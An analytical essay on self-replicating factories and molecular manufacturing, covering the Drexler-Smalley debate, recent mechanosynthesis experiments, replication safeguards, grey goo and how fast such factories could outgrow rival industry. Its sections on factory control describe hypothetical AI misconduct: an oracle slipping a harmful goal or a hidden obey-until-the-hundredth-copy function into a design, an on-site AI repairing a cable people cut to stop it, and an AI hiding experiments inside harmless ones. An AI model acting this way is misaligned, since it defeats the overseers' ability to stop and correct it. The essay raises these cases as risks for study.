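Drexler estimated that a complete replicator, with several arms and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, but he assumed a billion to be safe. Placing a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, which would turn one replicator into about 69 billion. In one version, which Freitas and Merkle also describe, the replicator floats in a liquid that supplies its fuel and materials, and it builds in a vacuum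 inside its shell.

In his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler instead proposed a factory of fixed machines. Freitas and Merkle report that it would weigh about 1 kg and make about 1 kg of products an hour from a solution of small organic molecules. Sorting devices would pick out the molecules and orient them. Mills, which repeat a single operation, would join them into blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and robot arms would join the blocks into larger and larger pieces. No machine inside could copy itself, but if the factory could make all its own components, it could build a second factory in about an hour.

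Molecular manufacturing would need an enormous number of machines. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one arm placing a million atoms a second would take 1.6 trillion years to assemble it. Finishing in an hour would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ arms. But Freitas and Merkle estimate that the arm described in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, or roughly ten million with its supports. Even with their supports, all the arms together would weigh only about 3 grams.

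The factory also has to assemble tiny blocks into large products. If each stage joins 1,000 pieces into a cube, with ten along each edge, the cube is ten times as wide as each piece. Ten such stages multiply the width by ten billion, enough to get from a single atom to an object a few metres across. The machines in the later stages are larger and slower, but they handle far fewer pieces.

Chris Phoenix designed a factory of this general kind in more detail in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003). His design combined many small fabricators, since one alone could never build anything large. After considering power, radiation damage and the joints between blocks, he concluded that the factory should be able to duplicate itself.

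In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued that self-replicating factories do not need free-living replicators. The fabricators stay in one place and depend on the factory for instructions, power and refined chemicals. Capacity still grows exponentially, because the fabricators together can build another factory. Each fabricator is also simpler to design, because it does not have to carry a complete set of plans, find its own raw materials or move about.

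By then the image of the floating replicator had done lasting damage. Drexler wrote in a later preface to his first book that a misreading of it had made molecular manufacturing taboo in the United States for a decade.

### The exchange between Drexler and Smalley

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world". Freitas and Merkle point out that his objections were to mechanosynthesis, the use of machines to position molecules so that they react, and not to self-replication. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces four letters in which the two men argued about mechanosynthesis.

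Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms near a reaction. Since fingers are made of atoms too, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move whole reactive molecules, and the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours without anything holding them. Smalley answered that a larger molecule has more atoms that can move out of place during the reaction, so it would need even more fingers.

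Drexler had mentioned enzymes and ribosomes, the structures in cells that assemble proteins, as examples of precise chemistry without fingers. Smalley agreed that they work, but said they do so only in water. Living things can't make crystals of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium, so he argued that a machine that relied on enzymes couldn't build a radio or a laser. A machine that worked without water would, he said, need a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries. Smalley also asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would notice and correct its mistakes.

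Drexler explained that his factory would contain no enzymes. Its conveyors and arms would bring together only the molecules that should react, whereas molecules in a liquid meet at random. He expected well-chosen reactions to run a million times a second and to fail as rarely as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the molecules, their positions or the atoms around them, or choose a different product. Spare machines would take over from broken ones.

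This did not convince Smalley. He accepted that two molecules will react if an arm pushes them together, but thought they would usually react in the wrong way. The atoms have to follow one specific path through a huge number of possible arrangements, and an arm controls only a few of their movements. He expected the list of reactions that work reliably to be "very, very short". A tool that could do better would have to resemble an enzyme, and so would need a liquid.

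Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because Smalley was criticising a design that Drexler had not proposed. Neither could show how many reactions would be reliable, which chemists could find out only by trying them. Drexler had calculations but no working example, and Smalley gave no general reason why the number had to be small.

### The 2006 review

Congress had meanwhile asked experts whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of its review of the US nanotechnology programme, answered this question and then considered Drexler's broader proposal.

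In self-assembly, molecules join without a machine to guide them, as water molecules do when they form ice. The committee found that this already works for materials and simple devices. It fails for complicated products because errors build up and nothing corrects them. If an average of one joint in 1,000 is faulty, about 37% of products with 1,000 joints are perfect, but only about one in 22,000 products with 10,000 joints is.

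Drexler's machines avoid this problem only if they make very few errors. To build large objects, they would also have to be very fast and waste almost no energy. The committee accepted that his arguments rest on established science, but many of the key ideas had never been tested experimentally. A computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to make it, and the tools for making these structures did not exist.

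The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would eventually reach, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 study of space travel by rocket and to later studies of space elevators. Rockets reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's study, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison does not favour either side.

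### Placing atoms one at a time

By 2006, researchers had moved single atoms with scanning tunnelling microscopes. This kind of microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and senses the surface through a tiny electric current. According to the National Research Council, a University of Illinois group used such a tip in the 1990s to remove chosen hydrogen atoms from silicon. In 2004, scientists linked to an Australian project used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in a silicon crystal.

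The most relevant recent work comes from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing. Its researchers, who include Freitas and Merkle, have inverted the microscope's usual arrangement, so that tall molecules stand on a silicon surface and a flat silicon chip above them serves as the building site. Each molecule has three legs and carries a pair of carbon atoms under a protective iodine atom.

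Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) used these molecules to add carbon to the chip, as they report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. They first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to make a place where carbon could bond. They then removed a molecule's iodine cap, lined the molecule up under that place, and brought the two together. Each approach went 0.05 nanometres (billionths of a metre) further than the last, until the carbon pair bonded to the chip and stayed there when they pulled the molecule away. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or −269°C.

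| Step | Successful attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on the silicon | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair into a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

At these rates, all four steps succeed in a row about 70% of the time. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. The four-atom chains matter because they rise from the surface, whereas earlier methods had mostly built structures that lay flat on it.

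A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), also describes removing atoms. On bare silicon, the original molecule left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. Blue and colleagues replaced one germanium atom in the molecule with carbon, to strengthen the bond that had been breaking, and shortened the legs. The new molecule pulled out a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin (−196°C). They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size, and could also remove stray atoms left by an earlier step.

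These experiments are strong evidence against Smalley's claim that pushing molecules together would usually produce the wrong reaction. They use no liquid or enzyme, and the equipment moves only up and down during the reaction. But so far the only reactions the company can perform reliably are adding carbon pairs and removing hydrogen or silicon atoms, on one kind of surface and far below room temperature.

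The reliability is also far below what a factory needs. A hundred successes in a hundred attempts could still mean a failure rate of about 3%. Drexler hoped for one error in a trillion operations. Even an error rate of one in a million would leave about 1,000 misplaced atoms in a billion-atom machine.

Neither paper gives a building speed, but the work is evidently slow, since Cowie and colleagues took a new image after every small step. Even at one carbon pair a second, placing a billion atoms would take 16 years. Each pair needs its own molecule, which chemists have to make by ordinary methods. The vacuum chamber, refrigeration and microscope also have to be supplied from outside. The 18-atom pattern is therefore a test of one operation, and is still far from a four-million-atom arm that could perform that operation.

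### Heat, and machines that work in water

The experiments would be harder at room temperature because heat makes small parts shake. If a spring of stiffness s holds a part in place, the part typically strays from its position by

x = √(k_B T/s)

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, a stiff arm with s = 10 newtons per metre strays by about 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between bonded carbon atoms. An arm 100 times less stiff strays by about 0.2 nanometres and could easily put a molecule in the wrong place. This is why Drexler made his arms short and thick. Warming an arm from 77 kelvin to room temperature roughly doubles the shaking.

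Cells use the random motion of molecules instead of resisting it. A reader of the online essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* recalled the argument in the book *Soft Machines* that random motion and self-assembly suit this scale better than rigid machinery. The reader also thought Freitas and Merkle's efforts to build with diamond had petered out because its surfaces are hard to work with. The Ottawa experiments show that the wider research programme has continued, but with silicon.

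Chemists have made progress with machines that work in liquids. Three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecules with moving parts that people can control. The National Research Council described an earlier hybrid, in which researchers altered a rotating protein so that adding zinc stopped it and removing the zinc started it again.

Proteins have become much easier to design. David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing new proteins by computer. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the other half for AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Designers can create molecular parts not found in nature, but a protein that folds correctly and binds to its target is only one component of a factory.

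### Cells as programmable factories

An AI might be able to reach molecular manufacturing through biology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that the machines sceptics doubt already exist in nature. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and they can copy themselves in less than a day. Their ribosomes follow instructions that specify the order in which to join amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Much the same ribosome works in bacteria, fruit flies and porcupines. In von Neumann's terms, the ribosome comes close to a universal constructor whose only parts are amino acids.

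Proteins can also help make other materials. In bone, for example, they guide calcium and phosphorus into a hard mineral. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that a sufficiently capable designer could use ribosomes to make protein tools, then use those to make smaller and more precise tools from stronger materials. Drexler had suggested a similar route in his reply to Smalley, starting with molecular machines in liquid and gaining more control at each stage.

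Yudkowsky and Soares expect the later machines to outperform cells because evolution is limited in what it can produce. A mutation that improves reproduction by 3% takes about 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also has trouble producing features that need several changes at once, such as a robot arm, which is of no use to a bacterium until it is complete. Most proteins hold their shape through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. Aircraft, which people designed using stronger materials, can carry ten thousand times as much as birds.

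Like duckweed, algae copy themselves quickly but are not general-purpose factories. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, suggests that replicators probably have to trade speed for generality. He thinks the simplest self-sufficient replicator may be the lichen, which grows slowly, although algae are also self-sufficient and grow quickly.

Szabo also raises the possibility that no arrangement of, say, ten million carbon atoms can copy itself in practice. The examples of aircraft and bone don't resolve this doubt, because they show only that stronger materials or new processes are possible, not that one small machine can combine all the processes it needs to copy itself.

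Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost all kinds of thinking, could probably solve these problems. They think the work mostly requires thought, and they guess that the testing need not take very long. But they acknowledge that the first AIs to surpass humans might not be able to solve these problems, and the main takeover scenario in their book does not depend on solving them.

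### Whether an AI could succeed without experiments

The online essay *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* disputes this guess about testing. It leaves open whether non-biological nanobots are possible and argues only that no AI could design one that works on the first attempt. A more intelligent AI can learn more from existing data, but the design would also require data that do not yet exist. To get them, someone would have to run new experiments on how the parts behave, build prototypes and report how they failed, which for now requires first-rate laboratories with human staff.

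The essay considers four replies:

- *Engineers often get a new circuit board right the first time.* They can do this because every chip on the board comes with thoroughly tested specifications. Nanomachines have no such stock of tested parts.
- *The AI could simulate everything, since physicists know the relevant laws.* The exact equations are far too demanding to solve for a large system, so scientists use approximations and check them by experiment.
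- *The AI could use existing cells.* Cells already copy themselves, but making them communicate and follow an AI's orders would take a great deal of research.
- *The AI could hide its experiments inside harmless ones.* Experiments on other subjects would yield little of the specific data it needs.

Commenters replied that approximate methods are often good enough. Chemists already calculate the behaviour of many molecules accurately without solving the full equations, and an AI could check better methods against the large amount of published data. It would need detailed simulations only for a small set of basic parts. It could also leave generous safety margins, as bridge builders did long before anyone could calculate stresses, and include several mechanisms for the same job in case some failed.

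Yudkowsky replied that the essay's style of reasoning would have failed in the past. In 2008, people told him that even a superintelligence could not predict how proteins fold. He thought it might be able to do so for proteins specially chosen to have predictable shapes. AlphaFold 2, which is far from superintelligent, later predicted the shapes of natural proteins in general.

AlphaFold is a good warning against calling a scientific problem unsolvable, but it does not show that an AI can do without experiments. As Yudkowsky himself says, it found patterns in an existing database of proteins. Laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures of those proteins. No comparable database exists for machines that place atoms. Another commenter noted that AlphaFold still makes errors, especially in flexible loops, and that small errors add up in a design with many parts.

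The Ottawa results give some support to both sides. When the original molecule pulls away from the chip, either of two bonds can break, and only one break leaves the carbon behind. Cowie and colleagues calculated bond strengths of 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts, which are too close for a designer to predict from them alone which bond would break. If anything, the calculation suggested that the carbon would not stay. In the experiments, it stayed more than nine times out of ten on the prepared surface, but only about half the time on bare silicon.

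But Blue and colleagues reasoned that a stronger bond would make the molecule pull out silicon instead, and the redesigned molecule did so every time. Theory predicted the result well where the difference in strength was large (5.488 electronvolts for the new bond) and poorly where it was small. A clever AI could therefore avoid many experiments by preferring designs where that difference is large, but it would still need to know which effects its calculations leave out.

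A fair test would be to have an AI predict the results of new molecular experiments before anyone runs them. The predictions would have to cover whole machines as well as single reactions. If a machine needs 100 new kinds of part, and each has a 95% chance of working as designed, the whole machine has a 0.6% chance of working the first time. If each part has a 99.9% chance, the machine has a 90% chance.

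Backup designs could make the machine much more likely to work. If the AI includes three independent versions of each part, any one of which is enough, and each version has a 95% chance of working, the machine has a 98.8% chance of working. But a mistake in the underlying theory could make all three versions fail together. Researchers could measure how often this happens by building the alternatives and comparing their failures.

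Another useful measure is how many rounds of trial a new molecular machine needs and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky and Soares's guess would look much stronger if better AI cut the number of rounds from hundreds to two or three for increasingly large machines, while the essay's prediction of a delay of years would be more believable if the number stayed high because each new part behaved unexpectedly. Existing evidence makes it likely that AI will greatly reduce the number of experiments, but gives little reason to expect that it can eliminate them.

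The essay's author expects the obstacle to shrink as laboratories become more automated and robots learn to do more physical work. Unlike an AI acting alone, an oracle's holder can hire scientists and buy equipment openly. The first molecular factory would still face execution limits, but it would need a few laboratories and skilled chemists instead of mines, steelworks and thousands of builders.

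### If molecular machines prove impossible

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that the dispute matters less than it seems. Even if nothing can build at the molecular scale better than living cells do, cells can grow into animals that build large things. A gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes (215 million gigabytes), enough for the designs of many machines. An engineered organism might therefore carry the plans for a power plant and build it from ordinary materials. If that is too speculative, robotic factories of ordinary size could copy themselves and replace human industry without new chemistry.

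The hybrid organism is the least convincing of these alternatives. Storing a design is easy compared with carrying it out, and no animal comes close to building a chip plant. A commenter on the essay proposed fast-growing animals controlled remotely by an AI. Another objected that known insects show nothing like the required abilities, and that millions of fly-sized bodies working together might overheat.

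The robotic factory is much more plausible because human industry already makes all its own machines. Its usefulness as a substitute would depend on how soon the holder needs the capacity. The table uses Drexler's one-hour factory, Carl Feynman's estimate for a small machine shop, and a rough figure for an automated economy.

| System | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold | Time to grow a million-fold |
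|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop molecular factory | 1 hour | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Small machine shop | 5 weeks | 1 year | 2 years |
| Automated economy | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |

The molecular factory could not keep up this pace for long on bought supplies. After 30 doublings, a 1 kg factory would become about a million tons of factories, which would need at least another million tons of refined chemicals to double again in the next hour. They would have to build their own chemical plants and power supply, and growth would then depend on how fast those could double. The advantage over ordinary machines would probably remain large, but smaller than the table suggests.

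The figure for the machine shop may also be optimistic. A commenter guessed that making everything in a machine shop, apart from electronics, special steels and a few other items, would take about five years, whereas Feynman had assumed one year of a machinist's work. With five years, his calculation gives a doubling time of six months instead of five weeks, so growing a million-fold would take ten years.

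The same commenter asked why anyone should expect a sudden jump from no self-replicating machines to one that outgrows all of industry. Machine shops can already make most of the parts for another machine shop, and they could reduce their imports in stages, as in the plans for lunar industry. Molecular manufacturing might also arrive gradually, by supplying a few components that are hard to make in ordinary factories, long before anyone could build a complete desktop factory.

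## Who or what gives the factory its orders

Machines break down whether they handle molecules or steel beams, and in a factory without workers, something has to notice each fault and decide what to do. The NASA team, in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), thought that inspecting and repairing machines might be vital to a real replicating system. An oracle can design such a factory but can't run it by answering occasional questions. The holder could have it run by a prewritten program, by people or the oracle working remotely, or by another AI on site.

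### A batch of faulty bearings

Suppose a furnace runs slightly too cool one night and leaves 400 bearings softer than they should be. They are the right size and weight, so they pass inspection. Robots fit 300 of them into machines and store the other 100 as spares. Three months later the bearings start to wear, the machines shake, and the parts they cut come out slightly wrong.

A fixed program follows rules its designer wrote in advance. Under one such rule, a robot might replace any bearing that vibrates too much. If the bearing failed because it was too soft, and the spare is just as soft, the spare will soon fail too. If the program has a rule for repeated failures, it stops the line. Otherwise the robot keeps fitting soft bearings, and the vibrating machines make bad parts for the next factory.

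The oracle could write thousands more rules, but they would cover only the faults it had foreseen. If every factory had one unforeseen fault a month, the holder would have to send a technician to the first factory once a month. After ten doublings, there would be 1,024 factories and about 34 visits a day.

People in a control room could handle the bearings better. They would see that all the failed bearings date from the same night, check the furnace's temperature record, and order the robots to scrap the spares and replace the rest. The NASA team considered this arrangement for the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the factory's computer could only pass on commands from workers on Earth, or it could do the routine work while people supervised. Remote control also lets engineers postpone developing automatic control, which is why the Johns Hopkins students drove their Lego robots by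 hand.

Human attention then limits growth. If a factory needs a person to settle 24 questions a day and each takes 20 minutes, it occupies one person for a full eight-hour shift, so 1,024 factories occupy 1,024 people. The real number might be lower, because factories of the same design will often develop the same faults, and one diagnosis can apply to all of them.

The holder could instead send the sensor readings to the oracle and ask what the robots should do next. The oracle might trace the fault to the furnace within seconds. As long as a person reads each answer and decides whether to pass it on, the oracle is still only answering questions. But if the factory needs one instruction a second and a person takes ten seconds to understand it, ten people have to read constantly to keep one factory running. They would probably start approving instructions unread. If the holder removes these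 readers and connects the oracle's answers directly to the machines, the oracle has continuous control of the factory.

An AI on the site needs no link to the outside. It could notice the pattern, test a spare bearing, correct the furnace and repair the affected machines. It could also handle events that nobody foresaw, such as a flooded store or a new impurity in the ore. To do this it needs a goal, such as keeping up production, along with the freedom to choose how to pursue it and the equipment to carry out its choices. That makes the factory an autonomous agent, with the powers that the oracle's builders withheld from the oracle.

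An oracle still in its box could pass a harmful goal to the on-site AI, because it would probably have written that AI's software in answer to a question. Every new factory would contain another copy of the on-site AI. An AI with orders to keep up production might also repair a power cable that people had cut to stop the factory, treating the cut as an ordinary fault.

A more limited AI would be safer. The holder could let it choose from a short list of repairs and make it ask permission for anything else. Factories would sometimes stand idle until the holder answered, which would tempt the holder to lengthen the list. The NASA team expected its factory to start under remote control and become fully autonomous later. Freitas and Merkle also describe control moving inside the machines as the technology matures, and they warn that a replicator becomes less safe as it gathers information from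 more sources.

### Checking a design too large to read

The holder also has to trust the design. Engineers could study drawings of the thousand or so kinds of part in NASA's seed factory, but many faults come from the way parts affect one another. Checking all 499,500 pairs of a thousand kinds of part would take about 250 person-years at an hour per pair, and the engineers would still have to read the software.

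The design might contain a function that nobody asked for. For example, the control software could obey the holder's orders only until the factory had made its hundredth copy. An oracle with its own goals could add such a function, and so could a person who tampered with its answers. A design with no such function can still fail in untested conditions, such as a power cut during a flood.

Copying makes both problems worse because every factory has the same flaw. If the software fails on a certain date, all the factories fail together and none can repair the others.

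Faults can spread even when the blueprint is correct. Freitas and Merkle quote Chris Phoenix's example of a robot arm with a construction error that makes the same error more likely in the arms it builds. Yudkowsky compared this to prion diseases, in which a misfolded protein makes other proteins misfold without any change to the DNA. The soft bearings could spread this way if they made a grinding machine wobble and the machine then produced more bad bearings.

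Inspectors can confirm that parts match their drawings and that a steel beam has nothing hidden inside it. They can learn much less from looking at a chip with billions of transistors or at a trained neural network. Engineers can sometimes prove that a small program never issues a dangerous command, but the proof doesn't cover a worn sensor that gives the program false readings.

The holder could also ask a second team, or a different AI, to design the factory independently from the same requirements. If one design has a radio receiver in every robot and the other has none, the reviewers know to ask what the receivers are for. Comparing the designs can expose mistakes and additions that only one designer made, but not a mistake that both made. Shared mistakes are quite likely if both designers learned from the same data, or if the second is another copy of the oracle. Two sound designs would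 also differ in thousands of harmless ways, and someone would have to explain each difference.

In staged testing, engineers run one machine, then one production line, then a whole factory and its first copy, moving on only when each stage works. *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, similarly suggests letting researchers experiment freely on a small scale in sealed laboratories, but letting people build only approved products outside them.

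Tests are good at finding common faults. If a factory runs for 300 days without a dangerous fault, and the days are independent trials, the holder can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% a day. But at 1% a day, 1,024 factories would have about ten dangerous faults a day. A test that ends at the tenth copy would also miss a function that activates only at the hundredth.

### Copies that carry no instructions

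No check can rule out every flaw, so designers have proposed safeguards meant to limit the damage if something goes wrong. They proposed these for molecular machines, but most also apply to larger factories.

Von Neumann's machine gives each offspring a copy of its instruction tape. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle developed the *broadcast architecture*, in which the copies carry no instructions and one central computer stores the plans and transmits them one step at a time to every constructor. Each constructor carries out the step and waits for the next. Freitas and Merkle report that in 1992 Merkle called these constructors "gutless wonders" because they could barely follow an instruction to move an arm one nanometre to the left.

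The transmission guides each constructor through building another. The operator can then change the transmission to make all the constructors build something else, or switch it off to stop all copying. The constructors are also simpler, since they need no memory for plans and no computer to interpret them. A cell's nucleus similarly sends out instructions as messenger molecules, which up to ten million ribosomes follow. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle cite, researchers blocked the messages for a single protein and cut its production by 98%.

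Broadcasting the same orders to every machine suits identical machines in identical conditions. A million molecular arms in a pure liquid can all move left together, but a factory with soft bearings needs different orders from its neighbour. The central computer then has to receive reports from each factory and reply to each separately. The holder must again choose between slow human controllers and an AI in continuous control. That AI, or anyone who seized the transmitter, would now command every factory at once.

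Distance is another problem. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's path to nanotech part 3* suggests that engineers could keep the plans on Earth for all self-replicating machines used in space, and broadcast them. A signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon but can take more than twenty minutes to reach Mars, which is too long to wait if a robot is about to drop a load.

Losing the signal can also be dangerous. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, which require each robot to cut power to its motors and weapons within one second of losing its signal. If a smelter did the same, the metal inside it would soon solidify. It needs a stored program to shut it down slowly, so it can't rely entirely on broadcast instructions. Somebody could also record the broadcast and replay it, or add a memory to the machines. Encrypting the broadcast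 would make replaying it harder, but would not stop someone who had the plans and could rebuild the machines.

### Imported parts, copy limits and encrypted plans

A designer can make the machines depend on a part or fuel that they can't produce, so that copying stops when the supply stops. Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria that researchers altered so that they couldn't make thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacteria survive in the gut, which supplies thymidine, but die within 72 hours outside it. They could also live anywhere else that had thymidine, so it is safer to use an artificial substance that doesn't occur in nature.

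Dependent machines may also be easier to build. The Foresight Institute's *Self replicating machines and risk* compares a machine that makes tiny blocks from molecules with one that only joins ready-made blocks. The joining machine does perhaps a tenth of the work and could quite easily copy itself. The block-making machine would probably need 100 times as much mechanism to copy itself.

However, dependence on imports conflicts with an oracle holder's aim of full closure. The holder could deliberately keep one import, such as a chip containing a secret key. But with a stockpile, the factory would keep copying itself for some time after deliveries stopped, and a capable AI might eventually make a substitute using general-purpose machine tools.

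A copy limit ends replication after a set number of generations. Each machine could carry a counter, set the counter in each of its copies one lower, and stop copying itself if its own counter is at zero. The number of copies each machine can make must also be limited, because otherwise the first machine could make any number of first-generation copies. If each machine can make only two copies and copying ends after ten generations, there can never be more than 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 1,024 = 2,047 machines.

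One machine that failed to lower its counter could start a line with no limit, and that line would eventually outnumber all the others. The holder would also want a way to reset the counters when more factories were needed, and an intruder or the on-site AI might find it. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* reports that Ellery has also studied the safety of self-replicating machines. Freitas and Merkle report that "terminator" genes, which seed companies and researchers wanted to use to stop modified plants from spreading their genes, had only limited success.

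Encryption is meant to stop replicators from evolving. Evolution needs things that multiply, offspring that resemble their parents, and small differences that the offspring inherit. If a machine stores its plan in a suitably encrypted form, one copying error turns the decrypted plan into nonsense, and the offspring can't build anything. The machine can also calculate a short number from the plan, called a checksum, and halt if the number is wrong. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random error in four billion.

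These methods protect the information in the plan, but they don't prevent physical defects in the machines. A robot arm can pass on its own construction error, and a grinding machine can have soft bearings, even when their plans are perfect. Encryption also preserves any mistakes or hidden functions that the designer put in the plan. A machine that reads its own plan has to contain the key, so someone who captured the machine might be able to extract the key and write a new plan.

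### The Foresight guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and a partner organisation held a workshop in Monterey, California, to draft guidelines for molecular nanotechnology. Drexler and Merkle took part, and Freitas later reviewed the drafts. Under the guidelines, artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. The guidelines recommend the safeguards above, along with termination dates and audit trails for tracing each replicating system.

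*Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) turned the recommendations into scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments rate their own compliance from 0 to 5. Compliance is voluntary. Jacobstein cites as a precedent the American guidelines on genetic engineering, under which privately funded researchers submitted their plans for review even though they didn't have to. He admits that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. A holder who wants to outgrow every rival has a reason to remove safeguards that slow copying.

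Jacobstein defines an autonomous replicator as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build another like itself. He agrees with Phoenix and Drexler that manufacturing doesn't need such devices. A complete seed factory with its plans and an AI on site fits his definition, although it is far larger than the machines he had in mind.

The guidelines had some influence in Washington. In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study of safety standards for self-replicating machines, among other things. The final law asked only for a study of self-assembly, which the National Research Council included in its 2006 review.

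### Runaway replication

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as grey goo. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast this could happen, assuming a replicator of about 70 million atoms that copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed it down, it would turn the carbon in all living things into copies of itself in just over two hours.

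Travel and the need to collect materials would slow the replicators' spread. If they drifted on the wind from one place, they would take about a month to cover the Earth, but from 10,000 evenly spaced places they would need only six hours. Some designs need so much sulphur that collecting it could make copying 41 times slower.

Waste heat sets a stricter limit. Freitas estimated that living things have a total mass of 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and that converting each kilogram would release 100 megajoules, or 5 × 10²³ joules in all. If the Earth warmed by 4°C, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun. Radiating the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or roughly 20 months, and faster replicators would warm the planet by more than 4°C.

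| Warming | Shortest time for the last doubling |
|---|---|
| 4°C | 20 months |
| 19°C | 4 months |
| 39°C | 7 weeks |
| 92°C, when water boils | 2 weeks |

These times are probably too long. In the same paper, Freitas calculates that burning all living things would release about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat used to calculate the table. With that figure, the 20 months would become four months.

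Freitas concluded that people could detect the replicators early enough to stop them. The hardest case is a replicator that floats in the air, runs on sunlight and takes its carbon from carbon dioxide. Ignoring the time it needs to spread, he found that its descendants could block 1% of sunlight in less than two days and all of it about three and a half hours later. Sensitive dust monitors might detect them sooner. As a defence, he proposed a fleet of tiny robots that can't copy themselves and would sweep the air with fine nets. People would have to build the fleet beforehand, with technology as advanced as the attacker's. The computer scientist Bill Joy thought such a defence looked too dangerous to use.

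An accident of this kind is unlikely. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, lists five abilities that the replicator would need in one tiny package. It would have to move around, protect itself with a shell, carry its plans and a computer, break down whatever it found, and build copies from the results. The fabricators in a desktop factory would have only the last ability, and would do nothing if removed from it.

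In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had distracted people from more serious issues. In a paper that year, he and Phoenix accepted that someone could build a dangerous replicator on purpose, but thought it would be very difficult and bring little reward. Drexler was more worried about weapons, which would be easier to make and attract more funding. He and Phoenix still wanted a ban on building anything like a dangerous replicator, and Freitas had already called for a moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle concede that a safe design does not stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

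A self-replicating factory could get out of control without mutating, if people had no way to change its orders. In Philip K. Dick's 1955 story *Autofac*, automatic factories keep following their original orders and using up raw materials after a war because people can't tell them it is over. In a 1972 lecture, the physicist Freeman Dyson imagined an "egg machine" that would grow into an industrial complex of any size, but he assumed that its programs would always remain under human control.

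People would have much longer to react to self-replicating factories than to microscopic replicators, because each doubling would probably take months or years instead of minutes. To stop the factories, people would need either a shutdown command that the factories still accepted or control over their power, ore or imported parts.

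## What power the factories bring and who could take it

People who can stop self-replicating factories may also be able to take them from whoever controls them. How much they would gain depends on how far the factories have outgrown everyone else's industry by then.

### Overtaking the rest of the world

Suppose a holder starts with 0.1% of the world's industry, all of it self-replicating, while everyone else's industry stays the same size. Rivals then have 999 units of capacity for the holder's one. Ten doublings turn one unit into 1,024, which puts the holder slightly ahead of all the others combined. This takes ten years if capacity doubles every year, 80 weeks if every eight weeks, and 100 days if every ten days. If rivals grew by 3% a year, a holder whose capacity doubled every year would need about 10.4 years.

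Even 0.1% of the world's productive physical capital is a lot of industry. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson puts the total at about $400 trillion, so 0.1% is $400 billion, or about 17 years of investment at Tesla's 2026 rate. A holder who started with $400 million would need ten doublings to reach it.

Now suppose rivals copy the design after two years, and their new factories double as fast as the holder's.

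| Doubling time | Time to match rivals who stand still | Holder's capacity when rivals start copying |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 years | 0.4% of everyone else's industry |
| Eight weeks | 80 weeks | 8 times everyone else's industry |
| Ten days | 100 days | As much as land and energy allow |

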